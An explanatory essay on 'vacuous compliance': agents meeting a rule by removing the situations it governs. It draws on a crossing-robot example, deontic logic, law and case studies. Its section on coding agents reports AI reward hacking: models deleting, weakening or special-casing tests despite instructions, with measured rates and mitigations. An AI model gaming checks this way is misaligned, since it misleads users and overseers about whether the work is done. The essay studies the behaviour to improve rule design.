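# Writing prohibitions that an agent cannot satisfy by removing the situations they govern

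## What is vacuous compliance?

Vacuous compliance means having no violations of a rule because one has removed the situations or things the rule is about. Suppose a delivery robot's route runs over a pedestrian crossing, and the robot must never drive through the crossing while someone is on it. The robot can comply by waiting until the person has reached the other side. It can also comply by locking the gate that leads to the crossing, so that nobody sets foot there and the rule never applies. A log would show zero violations either way. This problem arises for anyone who writes rules for agents that can alter their surroundings. Researchers have studied it in deontic logic (the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition), program checking, moral philosophy, criminal law, and reinforcement learning (a family of methods by which a program learns through trial and error to collect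 as much reward as possible).

### The crossing robot

The robot makes 10 trips, each of which adds 10 to its score. On each trip, a pedestrian appears with probability 0.5, and waiting for that pedestrian subtracts 1. Before the first trip, the robot can also take three other actions, once each. Locking the gate subtracts 2 and keeps all pedestrians away. Sounding a horn also subtracts 2 and scares most of them off, lowering the probability to 0.1. Luring people to the crossing, say with music, subtracts 1 and raises the probability to 1. The table gives the average score over many repetitions of the ten trips, before any penalty for breaking the rule. In every row except the first, the robot yields to any pedestrian who appears.

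| What the robot does | Cost of the act | Expected pedestrians | Expected cost of waiting | Expected violations | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives through | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Locks the gate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Sounds the horn | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 97 |
| Yields | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Lures people | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 89 |

Driving through has the highest payoff and breaks the rule five times on average. A large enough penalty per violation makes it unattractive but does not change the other four payoffs, because those options involve no violations. Among those four, locking comes out ahead of yielding by 3 and the horn by 2. On average, five people would have crossed. The lock keeps out all five and the horn keeps out four, and the robot's payoff does not include their loss.

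### Triggers, violations and empty truths

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, whether someone is on the crossing, and whether the gate is locked. A policy tells the agent what to do in each state. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) sets out the usual formal version, in which a policy gives each available action a probability in each state and may also depend on the time. The robot's policy can include waiting for pedestrians or locking the gate before the first trip.

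A rule, by contrast, sets a standard for policies. It demands or forbids something under a condition, called its trigger. Here the trigger is a pedestrian on the crossing. An agent violates the rule when the trigger holds and the agent does not act as the rule requires. The agent can therefore prevent a violation either by responding to the trigger as required or by ensuring that the trigger does not hold.

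The two ways are equivalent in standard logic. Let p stand for "someone is on the crossing" and q for "the robot waits". Logicians read "if p then q" as a material conditional, a statement whose truth depends only on whether p and q are actually true. It is false only when p is true and q is false, and true in the other three cases, so it is equivalent to "not both p and not-q". In everyday speech, people usually mean more than this. Someone who hears that the robot waits if a person is on the crossing takes it to mean that the robot would wait if a person came, which a material conditional doesn't imply.

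A conditional "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, whatever q may be, and logicians call it vacuously true. Suppose a locked gate keeps everyone off a crossing for a day. The statement "whenever someone was on the crossing, the robot waited" is then true of that day, and so is "whenever someone was on the crossing, the robot drove straight through". The two statements would conflict only if someone had been on the crossing.

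Vacuous satisfaction, the purely logical case, is common and mostly harmless. The honest robot that only ever yields meets no pedestrian on an average of five of its ten daily trips, and on those trips it satisfies its rule vacuously. On average, once in 1,024 days it meets nobody on any trip, so the rule holds vacuously all day, though the robot did nothing to cause this. Vacuous compliance requires an agent that causes the rule to hold vacuously.

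A record of success does not show which of these happened. Bacchiani gives an example from FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. An extra clause in the specification requires that if the agent ever visits a square labelled "act", it must later visit one labelled "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and avoid every hole. One passes through "act" and then "reset". The other avoids "act", so it satisfies the clause only because it never triggers it. Both paths satisfy the specification with certainty and earn the same reward. It would be odd to call the detour a trick, though, because nothing in the example suggests that the agent should have visited "act" or that anyone was worse off because it didn't. The locked gate has the same logical form, so the complaint against it must be based on something other than logic.

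### Five routes to a clean record

An agent can reach zero violations without respecting the rule in at least five ways: it can remove the trigger, remove the thing the rule protects, bring about an exception, keep a deadline from expiring, or disable itself. The lock removes the trigger, and the horn belongs in the same category, although it only makes the trigger rarer.

A gardener under the rule "no plant in this greenhouse may wilt" can comply by digging up the plants. Philosophers know this problem, removal of the protected thing, from the ethics of having children. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, much as a reason to keep a promise is conditional on having made one. *Against conditional beneficence*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the equivalence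 from the last section to object that the goal "if p then q" is the same as the goal of avoiding p together with not-q. For people, the goal becomes that nobody should exist with a bad life, which an empty world meets as well as a happy one. The reply treats this as a fatal defect because people, unlike promises, have value in themselves. Whichever side is right about procreation, a rule that only forbids a bad condition of some thing is satisfied equally well by keeping the thing in good condition and by not having it at all.

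Many rules have exceptions, and an agent may arrange for one to apply. In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call it norm avoidance when a learning agent follows the formal rules of a norm but gets round its purpose through a loophole. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of a version of Pac-Man in which the player's character must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-protection. Eating ghosts also earns points, so an agent that maximises points has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts, although the exception was meant as a last resort. Alcaraz's formal definition covers only cases where an exception suspends the norm and the agent then does what the norm would otherwise forbid. It excludes the robot behind its locked gate, because that robot never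 does anything the rule would forbid.

Criminal lawyers have long disagreed about where the wrong lies in such cases. In an example from Alexander (2021), Alice wants to flood Ben's farm, so she dynamites a dam to put a town at risk and then diverts the river onto the farm as the lesser evil. Alexander holds that her culpable act was setting off the dynamite, and that once the dam had gone she was right to divert the river and arguably had a duty to do so. Christopher (2017) reports in *Exculpation as Inculpation* that criminal law predominantly denies a defence to anyone who contrived the conditions for it, such as a person who taunts another into attacking in order to kill in self-defence. Most theorists would instead grant the defence and punish the contriving. Their approach seems to give better guidance, because denying Alice the defence would give her a reason to let the town flood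 once the dam was broken.

An agent can also avoid violating a rule with a deadline by keeping the deadline from arriving. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) describes an obligation by three elements: a trigger that puts it in force, a requirement, and a deadline, which is itself an event in the process. When the obligation is to achieve something, the requirement must become true at some point between the trigger and the deadline. A process complies automatically if the trigger never occurs, and fails only if the trigger occurs and the deadline then arrives with the requirement still unmet. Suppose a clerk must refund a customer before the file closes, but never issues the refund or closes the file. Under this definition, the clerk has neither failed nor complied. The paper rules this case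 out by assuming that the last step of every process brings the deadline with it. That assumption is reasonable for a flow chart, but it does not hold for an agent that can put off the closing event forever.

The remaining route to vacuous compliance relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that nobody has an obligation to do what they are unable to do. If the robot's rule is to wait whenever it is able to, a robot that lets its brakes wear out commits no further violations. People do not appear to accept this excuse in their ordinary moral judgements. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment about a man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon and can no longer get there, in one version because he chose not to leave in time. Participants judged whether he still ought to keep the promise. They report that people's judgements in recent experiments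 do not follow the principle. So this route works only where the rule-writer has excused inability whatever its cause.

### When removing the trigger is the right thing to do

Removing the situation that triggers a rule is often innocent and sometimes a duty. The *Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004*, which governs fire authorities in England and Wales, requires them in section 7 to make provision for extinguishing fires, so the trigger is a fire. Section 6 requires them to promote fire safety, including by advising people how to prevent fires, which makes the trigger rarer. An authority that disconnected its emergency line would also have fewer fires to attend, but it would breach section 7, which requires arrangements for dealing with calls for help.

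Promises work similarly. A person who knows she could not keep a promise is right not to make it, and she breaks no promise by staying silent. Frick and his critic agree that there is also no merit in making promises just to keep them. The robot that lures people to the crossing so that it can yield to them makes the same mistake.

Engineers remove triggers at real crossings. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy to Invest $1.1 Billion*, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) offered money to build overpasses and underpasses "so cars and trains never meet", and to move tracks so that a crossing can close. It reported more than 2,000 incidents and 300 deaths a year at railroad crossings. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a general ranking of workplace safety measures, also puts eliminating the hazard first, ahead of protective barriers, which rank ahead of careful working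 practices. On that scale, a locked gate might even seem to rank above a robot's habit of giving way.

But the hazard at the crossing is the robot. Eliminating it would mean sending the robot by another road, whereas the lock removes the people exposed to it. An overpass lets both drivers and trains get where they were going, but the lock stops pedestrians from crossing for the robot's convenience. One mark of the objectionable cases is therefore that the loss falls on people other than the agent. It can't be the only mark, because a robot whose brakes have failed should lock the gate even though that also shuts people out.

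Alcaraz looks to causes and motives instead. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed outside. Someone who already had a dog, or who wanted one anyway, did nothing questionable by walking it. One can test the robot's motive by arithmetic, unlike the dog owner's. If waiting carried no penalty, the robot would earn a reward of 100 for yielding and 98 for locking, so it would leave the gate alone. Locking becomes the better choice only when the penalty for each wait exceeds 0.4, so the robot's only reason to lock the gate is to avoid the penalty of obeying the rule. A fire authority would have reason to prevent fires even if putting them out took no effort, because a fire does damage before the engine arrives.

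Alcaraz admits that it is hard to legislate about motives. A law against evasive dog adoption would probably stop genuine dog lovers as well, and people can lie about why they want a dog. Alcaraz would hold artificial agents to a stricter standard, arguing that they have no rights for such a restriction to infringe. This answers the objection that the restriction wrongs the agent, but the restriction would also endanger pedestrians by stopping a robot with failed brakes from keeping them off the crossing.

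### The test for a specification

A specification is whatever the designer writes down to govern the agent, such as a formula, a list of forbidden acts, or a scheme of rewards and penalties. How well it handles the crossing depends on whether it makes yielding the robot's best option, ahead of locking, using the horn or luring, and on which innocent acts it forbids by mistake.

The test should include luring because it exposes the flaw in the obvious repair. Suppose the designer gives the robot a bonus of 2 each time it yields. Yielding rises from 95 to 105, above the lock, which stays at 98, and the horn, which rises to 99. But luring rises to 109, so the robot now attracts people into its path.

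A plain ban on acts that change how many pedestrians come to the crossing does better on the first question. It rules out the lock, the horn and the music, and if the penalty is more than 1 per violation, yielding also beats driving through. The ban does badly on the second question because it also forbids a footbridge and forbids the robot to sound its horn to warn someone about to step into the path of a truck.

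## Do people and AI systems do this in practice?

Landowners in North Carolina in the 1980s faced almost the same choice as the hypothetical crossing robot. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm a listed animal, and harm includes damaging the habitat it lives in. One listed species, the red-cockaded woodpecker, nests in old pines. Owners may not cut the trees that woodpeckers on their land need, but if there are no woodpeckers, they may cut all their trees, even equally suitable ones. They can therefore legally avoid the restriction by cutting the trees before the birds arrive.

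### Woodpeckers and pines

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) examines how often owners did this. Woodpeckers usually nest in pines more than 70 years old, although they sometimes use trees of 40. They may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. An owner can keep them away by cutting the pines before they grow old. Under federal guidelines from 1985, an owner had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the timber income lost to a colony on 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

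Lueck and Michael first worked out when cutting early pays. Let g be the probability that woodpeckers move in if the trees stay up, and d the probability that the government then finds them. Let B be the value of cutting the trees at the best time, A the smaller income from restricted land (for instance, from selling pine straw as mulch), and C the cost of cutting too soon. An owner who cares only about money cuts early when

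g × d × (B − A) > C.

The left side is the loss the owner expects from the rule, and the right side is what the owner gives up to remove the trigger. The robot's choice has the same form. It expects to lose 5 by waiting for pedestrians and can avoid this by giving up 2 for the lock.

If owners reason this way, those near existing colonies should cut more often and sooner. Lueck and Michael tested this with US Forest Service surveys of randomly selected plots, which inspectors visited in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They used 1,199 private plots of pine or mixed forest within the woodpecker's historical range, 385 of which the owners cut between the two visits. For each plot, they counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles. They then estimated how the chance of cutting varied with the count, holding constant the age and value of the timber, the type of tree, the productivity of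 the land and the type of owner. The table gives their estimates for the 15-mile count. Seven colonies is the average for the coastal counties with the fewest woodpeckers, and 171 is the average for the five counties with the most, in the Sandhills region.

| Age of the trees | Chance of cutting, no colonies | Chance of cutting, 7 colonies | Chance of cutting, 171 colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 28.0% | 33.8% |
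| 50 years | 44.1% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 61.7% | 67.8% |

A great many woodpecker colonies raised the chance of cutting by 6 or 7 percentage points, but a few made almost no difference. Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees 3.3 years younger on average than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that everyone cut slightly early. If a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. One owner, Ben Cone, began cutting at 40 years instead of 80 because of the woodpeckers on his property.

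They estimate that owners in the Sandhills alone cut between 4,125 and 13,318 acres of mature pine to avoid the Act. Under ideal conditions, that land could have housed 21 to 67 colonies. Only 84 colonies lived on private land there in the early 1980s, so the loss could have been serious for the species even though most owners did nothing unusual.

The evidence is good for a study of this kind, since the sample is large and random and the predictions came from an explicit model, but it is indirect. The effect is statistically significant for the 10-mile and 15-mile counts but not for the 5-mile count, where the threat should be greatest. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots were already under restriction, so their owners couldn't cut. Woodpeckers are also concentrated in a few counties, and any other reason for cutting timber there would produce a similar pattern. For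 example, the study had no data on how far each plot was from a sawmill. It also could not estimate the Act's overall effect on habitat, because the Act stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting.

Later work supports the finding for the 1980s and suggests that it depended on the rules of the time. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and more likely to clear everything when they did. But Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s. By then the government had halved the acreage an owner had to protect and had introduced safe harbor agreements, which limit an owner's future duties. Both changes reduce the left side of the inequality, so the model predicts the decline, although other things may have changed too.

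It is less clear which owners responded. An earlier paper, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998), found the effect among timber companies but not among other private owners. The 2003 study found no significant difference in how often the two groups cut, but did not report separate estimates of how each responded to woodpeckers.

There are also many anecdotes. In a 1996 guide, the National Association of Home Builders told developers that the surest protection against the Act was to keep land in a state that no protected species could occupy. It called this the "scorched earth" technique. *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, felling mature pines once they heard that officials were mapping habitat. Unlike the plot data, such stories establish that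 some owners acted on this motive, but not how many did.

Of the five routes to a clean record, early cutting is clearly trigger removal, and the Act does not block it. Some owners reportedly prefer to "shoot, shovel, and shut up", which means killing the woodpeckers and hiding the bodies. That removes the protected thing, but the Act forbids killing the birds, so these owners are breaking the law and concealing it.

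### Patients in ambulances

An agent can delay the trigger of a rule, as some English hospitals did in the early 2000s. The government had set a target that patients spend no more than four hours in an emergency department, and the clock did not start while a patient was still in an ambulance. The government published ratings of each hospital, and managers who missed their targets risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that some hospitals made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.

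This also removes the trigger, but only temporarily. The rule "if a patient enters the department, deal with them within four hours" holds vacuously for anyone still in the car park. The hospital differs from the clerk who never closes a file because the clerk's duty is already in force. Unlike the landowner, the hospital eventually lets the trigger occur and then does what the rule requires. The delay harms the patient and anyone else who needs the ambulance. Bevan and Hood cite a report of a death in connection with such delays.

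There is fairly good evidence that this happened, but hardly any on how often. Bevan and Hood rely on a 2003 report by the Commission for Health Improvement, an official inspectorate, and do not say how many hospitals or patients were involved. They note that nobody systematically audited the figures and that evidence of manipulation emerged haphazardly. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey remembered leaving that quickly. Time spent in ambulances might explain some of that gap, but so could poor record-keeping.

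A queue of ambulances is weak evidence by itself, because ambulances also queue outside hospitals that are simply full. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that ambulance crews lost 606,000 hours to handover problems in 2015–16, not all of them because of the target. The target also did some good. The share of patients staying longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, and the National Audit Office found evidence that patients were more satisfied.

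Bevan and Hood mention two other cases of the same kind, both on anecdotal evidence. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and a voter complained to the prime minister in 2005 that many practices therefore refused to book appointments further ahead. Some surgeons were reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once the government published death rates. If a surgeon turns such a patient away, the patient's death can't count in the surgeon's death rate, but those patients often have the most to gain from surgery.

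Other responses to the targets did not involve triggers. About a third of ambulance services falsified their records, "correcting" response times so that calls answered in just over eight minutes appeared to meet an eight-minute target. One hospital did meet its target for new eye patients, but it took the resources from follow-up patients, whom the target did not cover. It cancelled and delayed their appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

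### A paused game of Tetris

An early software example is playfun, a program from 2013 that plays old Nintendo games. A companion program analyzed a short recording of a person playing and looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise as the player made progress. Playfun then tried many sequences of button presses and kept those that raised these numbers most. It did well at Super Mario Bros. but terribly at Tetris, in which a player must fit falling blocks into complete rows before they reach the top. It completed no rows, and just before the block that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

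Of the five routes, this is closest to keeping a deadline from expiring, since the loss never happens. But playfun had no rule against losing. In another game, Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when monsters had it cornered and resumed when its search found a way out. Playfun's programmer suspected that pausing looked like modest progress because a few numbers, such as the position in the background music, kept rising. The Tetris game illustrates the behavior in a single run, but it isn't evidence of how often trained agents do such things.

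### Coding agents and failing tests

The best recent evidence on AI comes from coding agents, language models that can edit files and run commands. Programmers check software with tests, short programs that run code and compare the result with the expected one. Telling an agent to make all the tests pass gives it a conditional rule that whenever a test runs, the code must produce the expected result. The agent can satisfy this rule by fixing the code or by deleting the test. If it deletes every test, "all the tests pass" is vacuously true.

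In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing a bug. To measure such behaviour, they took 103 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, and made them impossible. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected result so that correct code would fail. In the other, they added a check that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if a test was faulty, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

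On the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong result, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. On those with contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 did so 50% of the time, and o3 49%. The models cheated much less on the LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of those with one wrong result.

These rates cover every kind of cheating, and most kinds are ordinary reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Zhong and colleagues had a language model sort the successful cheats on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. Modifying tests accounted for more than 79% of cases for the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns whatever it expects. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory checks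 both succeeded.

Even "modifying tests" is too broad a category to count as trigger removal, because it covers different routes. In one of the published examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept the test but reversed it, so that it required two things to be the same instead of different. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways that coding agents tamper with tests, including weakened checks, altered expected results, and markers that make the testing software skip a test or treat its failure as expected.

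| What the agent does | What happens when the tests run | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a test or marks it to be skipped | The test doesn't run | Trigger removal |
| Marks a test as an expected failure | The test fails, but the failure doesn't count | Bringing about an exception |
| Changes the expected result or weakens the check | The test runs and accepts wrong output | None; the agent has changed the requirement |
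| Writes code that recognises the test | The test runs and the code gives a special answer | None; the agent has faked the response |

The case in the last row is also common in larger projects. *SpecBench* (2026) describes agents that stored the answers to the visible tests in a table instead of writing working software. All the tests ran, so the result was not vacuous.

None of these studies reports a rate for the first row of the table alone. ImpossibleBench can't show how often agents delete a test instead of fixing the code, because no correct fix would have passed. Some of the agents it counts as cheating may have helped the user. In the example from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the original check was wrong, and the agent left a comment explaining why. It disobeyed a clear instruction, but it did not hide a bug. An automated checker also flagged some solutions to the original, solvable tasks.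 Zhong and colleagues reviewed a sample of these and found that most did involve cheating, including modified tests, but they did not calculate a rate.

The eight models in ImpossibleBench all date from 2025. System cards, the reports in which developers describe their tests of a new model, provide some figures for 2026. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The corresponding rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. So hacking had become less common by April 2026 but still occurred. These figures again combine all kinds of hacking, and they are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, which used different tasks and prompts.

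How often agents cheat depends heavily on what they are told and what else they can do. On the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, although every prompt forbade modifying the tests. But stricter wording does not reliably reduce cheating. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 31.6% of the time with a prompt against hacking and 24.0% without it.

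When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) extends this idea by scoring whether the agent's report correctly identifies what is wrong with the test. Making the test files read-only worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing them, but it did not stop code that recognises a test.

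A deleted test also supports fewer conclusions about the robot than a locked gate would. An observer who saw everything would find no violation at the locked gate, or on land whose owner cut the pines before any woodpecker arrived. But if an agent deleted a test that correctly exposed a bug, the observer would see that the software still didn't work. Deleting the test is trigger removal under the rule "every test must pass", but the rule the programmer actually cares about is "the software must work". Under that rule, deleting the test is closer to switching off the camera at the crossing and driving through.

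The coding studies therefore show that language models will sometimes tamper with a check they cannot pass honestly, but not that a model would change the world outside its task to prevent a duty from arising, as the landowners did. Apart from experiments on norm avoidance in simple games, the evidence for that behaviour is still mostly about people.

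## Can deontic logic express the difference?

Deontic logic can express the difference between yielding to pedestrians and locking them out, but only if its description of the possible outcomes includes why a crossing is empty. The usual formulas for a conditional rule leave out the reason, so a landowner who fells his pines before any woodpecker arrives satisfies them as fully as one whose land never attracted a bird. Logicians have refined the formulas since the 1950s, mainly to solve puzzles about broken obligations, and some of the refinements help here too.

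### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright launched modern deontic logic in 1951, building on the analogy that "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" relate to one another much as "necessary", "possible" and "impossible" do. Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system that grew out of this work, uses Op for "it is obligatory that p", Pp for "it is permissible that p" and Fp for "it is forbidden that p". It defines P and F in terms of O. With ¬ for "not", Pp means ¬O¬p and Fp means O¬p.

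Logicians interpret these symbols with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is ideal relative to a given world if everything obligatory in the given world holds in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, Op is true when p holds in all the ideal worlds, Pp when p holds in at least one, and Fp when p holds in none. An ideal world can be unpleasant. If the robot's only duty is to wait for pedestrians, a world where it locks everyone out is as ideal as one where it waits five times.

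Three principles about obligation supplement ordinary logic. The arrow stands for the material conditional.

- K: O(p→q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and so is its condition, then its consequence is obligatory too.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Obligations never conflict.
- Necessitation: anything that logic alone can prove is obligatory.

### Two places for the "if"

Let p again stand for "someone is on the crossing" and q for "the robot waits". There are two obvious ways to write the robot's rule. In O(p→q), the obligation covers the whole conditional: it ought to be that, if someone is on the crossing, the robot waits. In p→Oq, the obligation covers only the waiting: if someone is on the crossing, the robot ought to wait.

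Under either formula, the robot does nothing wrong by locking the gate, but the reasons differ. Under O(p→q), locking the gate fulfils the robot's obligation, just as waiting would, because p→q is true in every world without a pedestrian. Under p→Oq, the lock stops the obligation from arising. The second formula is also very weak when nobody is on the crossing. Since p is then false, p→Oq is true whatever q is, so "if someone is on the crossing, the robot ought to drive through" is also true.

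O(p→q) has a further weakness, which is that it follows from O¬p, the claim that nobody ought to be on the crossing:

1. ¬p → (p→q) is the principle of vacuous truth, which ordinary logic can prove.
2. By necessitation, O(¬p → (p→q)).
3. By K, O¬p → O(p→q).

These steps hold for any q. If a city bans pedestrians from a road, it follows that the robot ought to wait if someone is there, and also that it ought to drive through if someone is there. The two conclusions are consistent because no pedestrian is on the road in any ideal world, so both conditionals hold vacuously. But a robot that meets someone who has ignored the ban cannot use them to decide whether to wait or drive through.

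An older puzzle by Alf Ross has the same structure. In standard deontic logic, if you ought to mail a letter, it follows that you ought to mail it or burn it. This is equivalent to an obligation to mail the letter if you don't burn it, which you can fulfil by burning it. The result is odd but does little harm, because burning the letter still violates the original obligation to mail it. When the only rule is O(p→q), an agent can satisfy it by making p false, and no stronger obligation forbids this.

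### Obligation as avoiding a sanction

Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently proposed defining obligation in terms of necessity. Anderson defined Op ("p is obligatory") as □(¬p → s), where □ means "necessarily" and s stands for a sanction. In words, p is obligatory if, necessarily, the sanction follows when p fails. He added an axiom that the sanction is not inevitable. Kanger used d for "all normative demands are met" and defined Op as □(d → p). The two versions are equivalent if s means that some demand has gone unmet.

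On this definition, the robot's rule O(p→q) becomes □((p∧¬q) → s), where ∧ means "and". This means that, necessarily, if someone is on the crossing and the robot does not wait, the sanction follows. Designers who attach a penalty to each violation use a similar idea.

Suppose the sanction is a loss of points and the robot can unplug the detector that records violations. Then there is a possible world in which someone is on the crossing, the robot drives through, and it loses no points. The sanction no longer follows necessarily, so the formula is false and the robot has no obligation to wait. The possibility of escaping the sanction cancels the obligation even if the robot never unplugs the detector. That can't be right, because a burglar who could bribe the police is still obliged not to steal.

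Anderson's later reading of the symbol avoids this result. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst, 2008) reports that by 1967 Anderson's constant stood for "the violation" or "the bad thing". Unplugging a detector does not prevent a violation, so the obligation still holds. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definition may become circular, because the idea of a violated demand already contains the idea of an obligation. This matters much less to a designer who only wants to state a rule than to a philosopher who wants to know what obligation is.

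The new reading deals with agents that tamper with the penalty, like the coding agent that deletes a test while the software still fails, but not with the locked gate. When the gate is locked, nobody is on the crossing, so even a perfect detector would find no violation, and s is false.

### Chisholm's puzzle and conditional obligation

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic has a more general problem with conditional duties. He described a man, Jones, in four sentences:

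1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "he tells them". Sentence 1 is then Og and sentence 4 is ¬g, but no way of writing the two conditionals keeps the four sentences both consistent and independent of one another.

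| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(g→t) | ¬g→O¬t | Jones ought to tell them and ought not to, which contradicts D |
| O(g→t) | O(¬g→¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g→Ot | ¬g→O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g→Ot | O(¬g→¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1, and sentence 2 from sentence 4 |

All the failures except the contradiction are cases of vacuous truth. Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 by the three-step derivation above, and sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 because sentence 4 makes its condition false. Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that takes effect when someone has violated another obligation. Deontic logicians now agree almost universally that no combination of O and a material conditional can express it. Standard deontic logic divides worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, so it cannot compare the non-ideal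 worlds in which Jones stays at home.

Bengt Hansson, Bas van Fraassen and David Lewis replaced this division with a ranking of worlds from better to worse. Conditional obligation, O(q|p), then means that q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. *The Logic of Conditional Obligation* (van Fraassen 1972) gives a version that works even if no world is best, in which O(q|p) is true when some attainable outcome with p and q has a higher value than every attainable outcome with p and without q. Chisholm's sentences can then all be true. The best worlds are those where Jones goes and tells his neighbours. Among the worlds where he stays at home, those where he tells them nothing are better than those where he raises false hopes.

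A conditional obligation may lapse when more facts are added. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* to the field gives an example in which I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know that it contains poison. The robot's duty to wait for a pedestrian could likewise lapse if a truck with no brakes were coming up behind it and would push the robot into the pedestrian if it waited.

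Conditional obligation avoids the vacuous truths because its truth depends only on worlds where p holds. Locking the gate does not make O(q|p) true, but it does not make it false or breach it either. Van Fraassen introduces the condition as something that will be the case because of "facts beyond our control or prior decisions", and asks what is best within those limits. This fits someone who finds a pedestrian in front of him better than it fits a robot with a key to the gate, since the robot can still partly determine whether there will be a pedestrian.

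Parent's *Why be Afraid of Identity?* examines when a conditional obligation becomes unconditional. In the semantics of Hansson and Lewis, one can infer Oq from O(q|p) only if p is not just true but settled, meaning that it holds in every world still possible. The robot's duty to wait therefore remains conditional as long as the robot can prevent the condition by keeping people off the crossing.

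### Violations and exceptions at the cottage

Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, use the regulations of an imaginary holiday cottage to distinguish an exception to a prohibition from a rule that applies once the prohibition has been violated. Under the regulations, there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence does not violate the prohibition, because it has an exception for that case. An inland owner with a white fence complies with the rule about colour but still violates the prohibition, and must pay any fine for having a fence.

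In an earlier paper, *Contrary-to-duty obligations* (1996), Prakken and Sergot argue that logics designed for rules with exceptions cannot express this difference. Such logics keep the rules consistent by letting one rule defeat another, so the rule about white fences would cancel the prohibition. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), by contrast, treat a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception that repairs the breach. That may describe a late fee that settles the matter, but it does not fit the cottage, where the owner still owes the fine after painting the fence white.

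The distinction affects how one should judge an owner who changes the trigger. An inland owner who takes down the fence to save on white paint has removed the trigger of the colour rule and done what the main rule demands. In another of Prakken and Sergot's examples, there must be no dog, and if there is a dog there must be a warning sign. An owner who gives the dog away to avoid putting up a sign is doing the right thing, whatever the motive. An owner who moves the cottage to the coast to build a fence has made an exception apply, and whether that is objectionable depends on why the exception exists.

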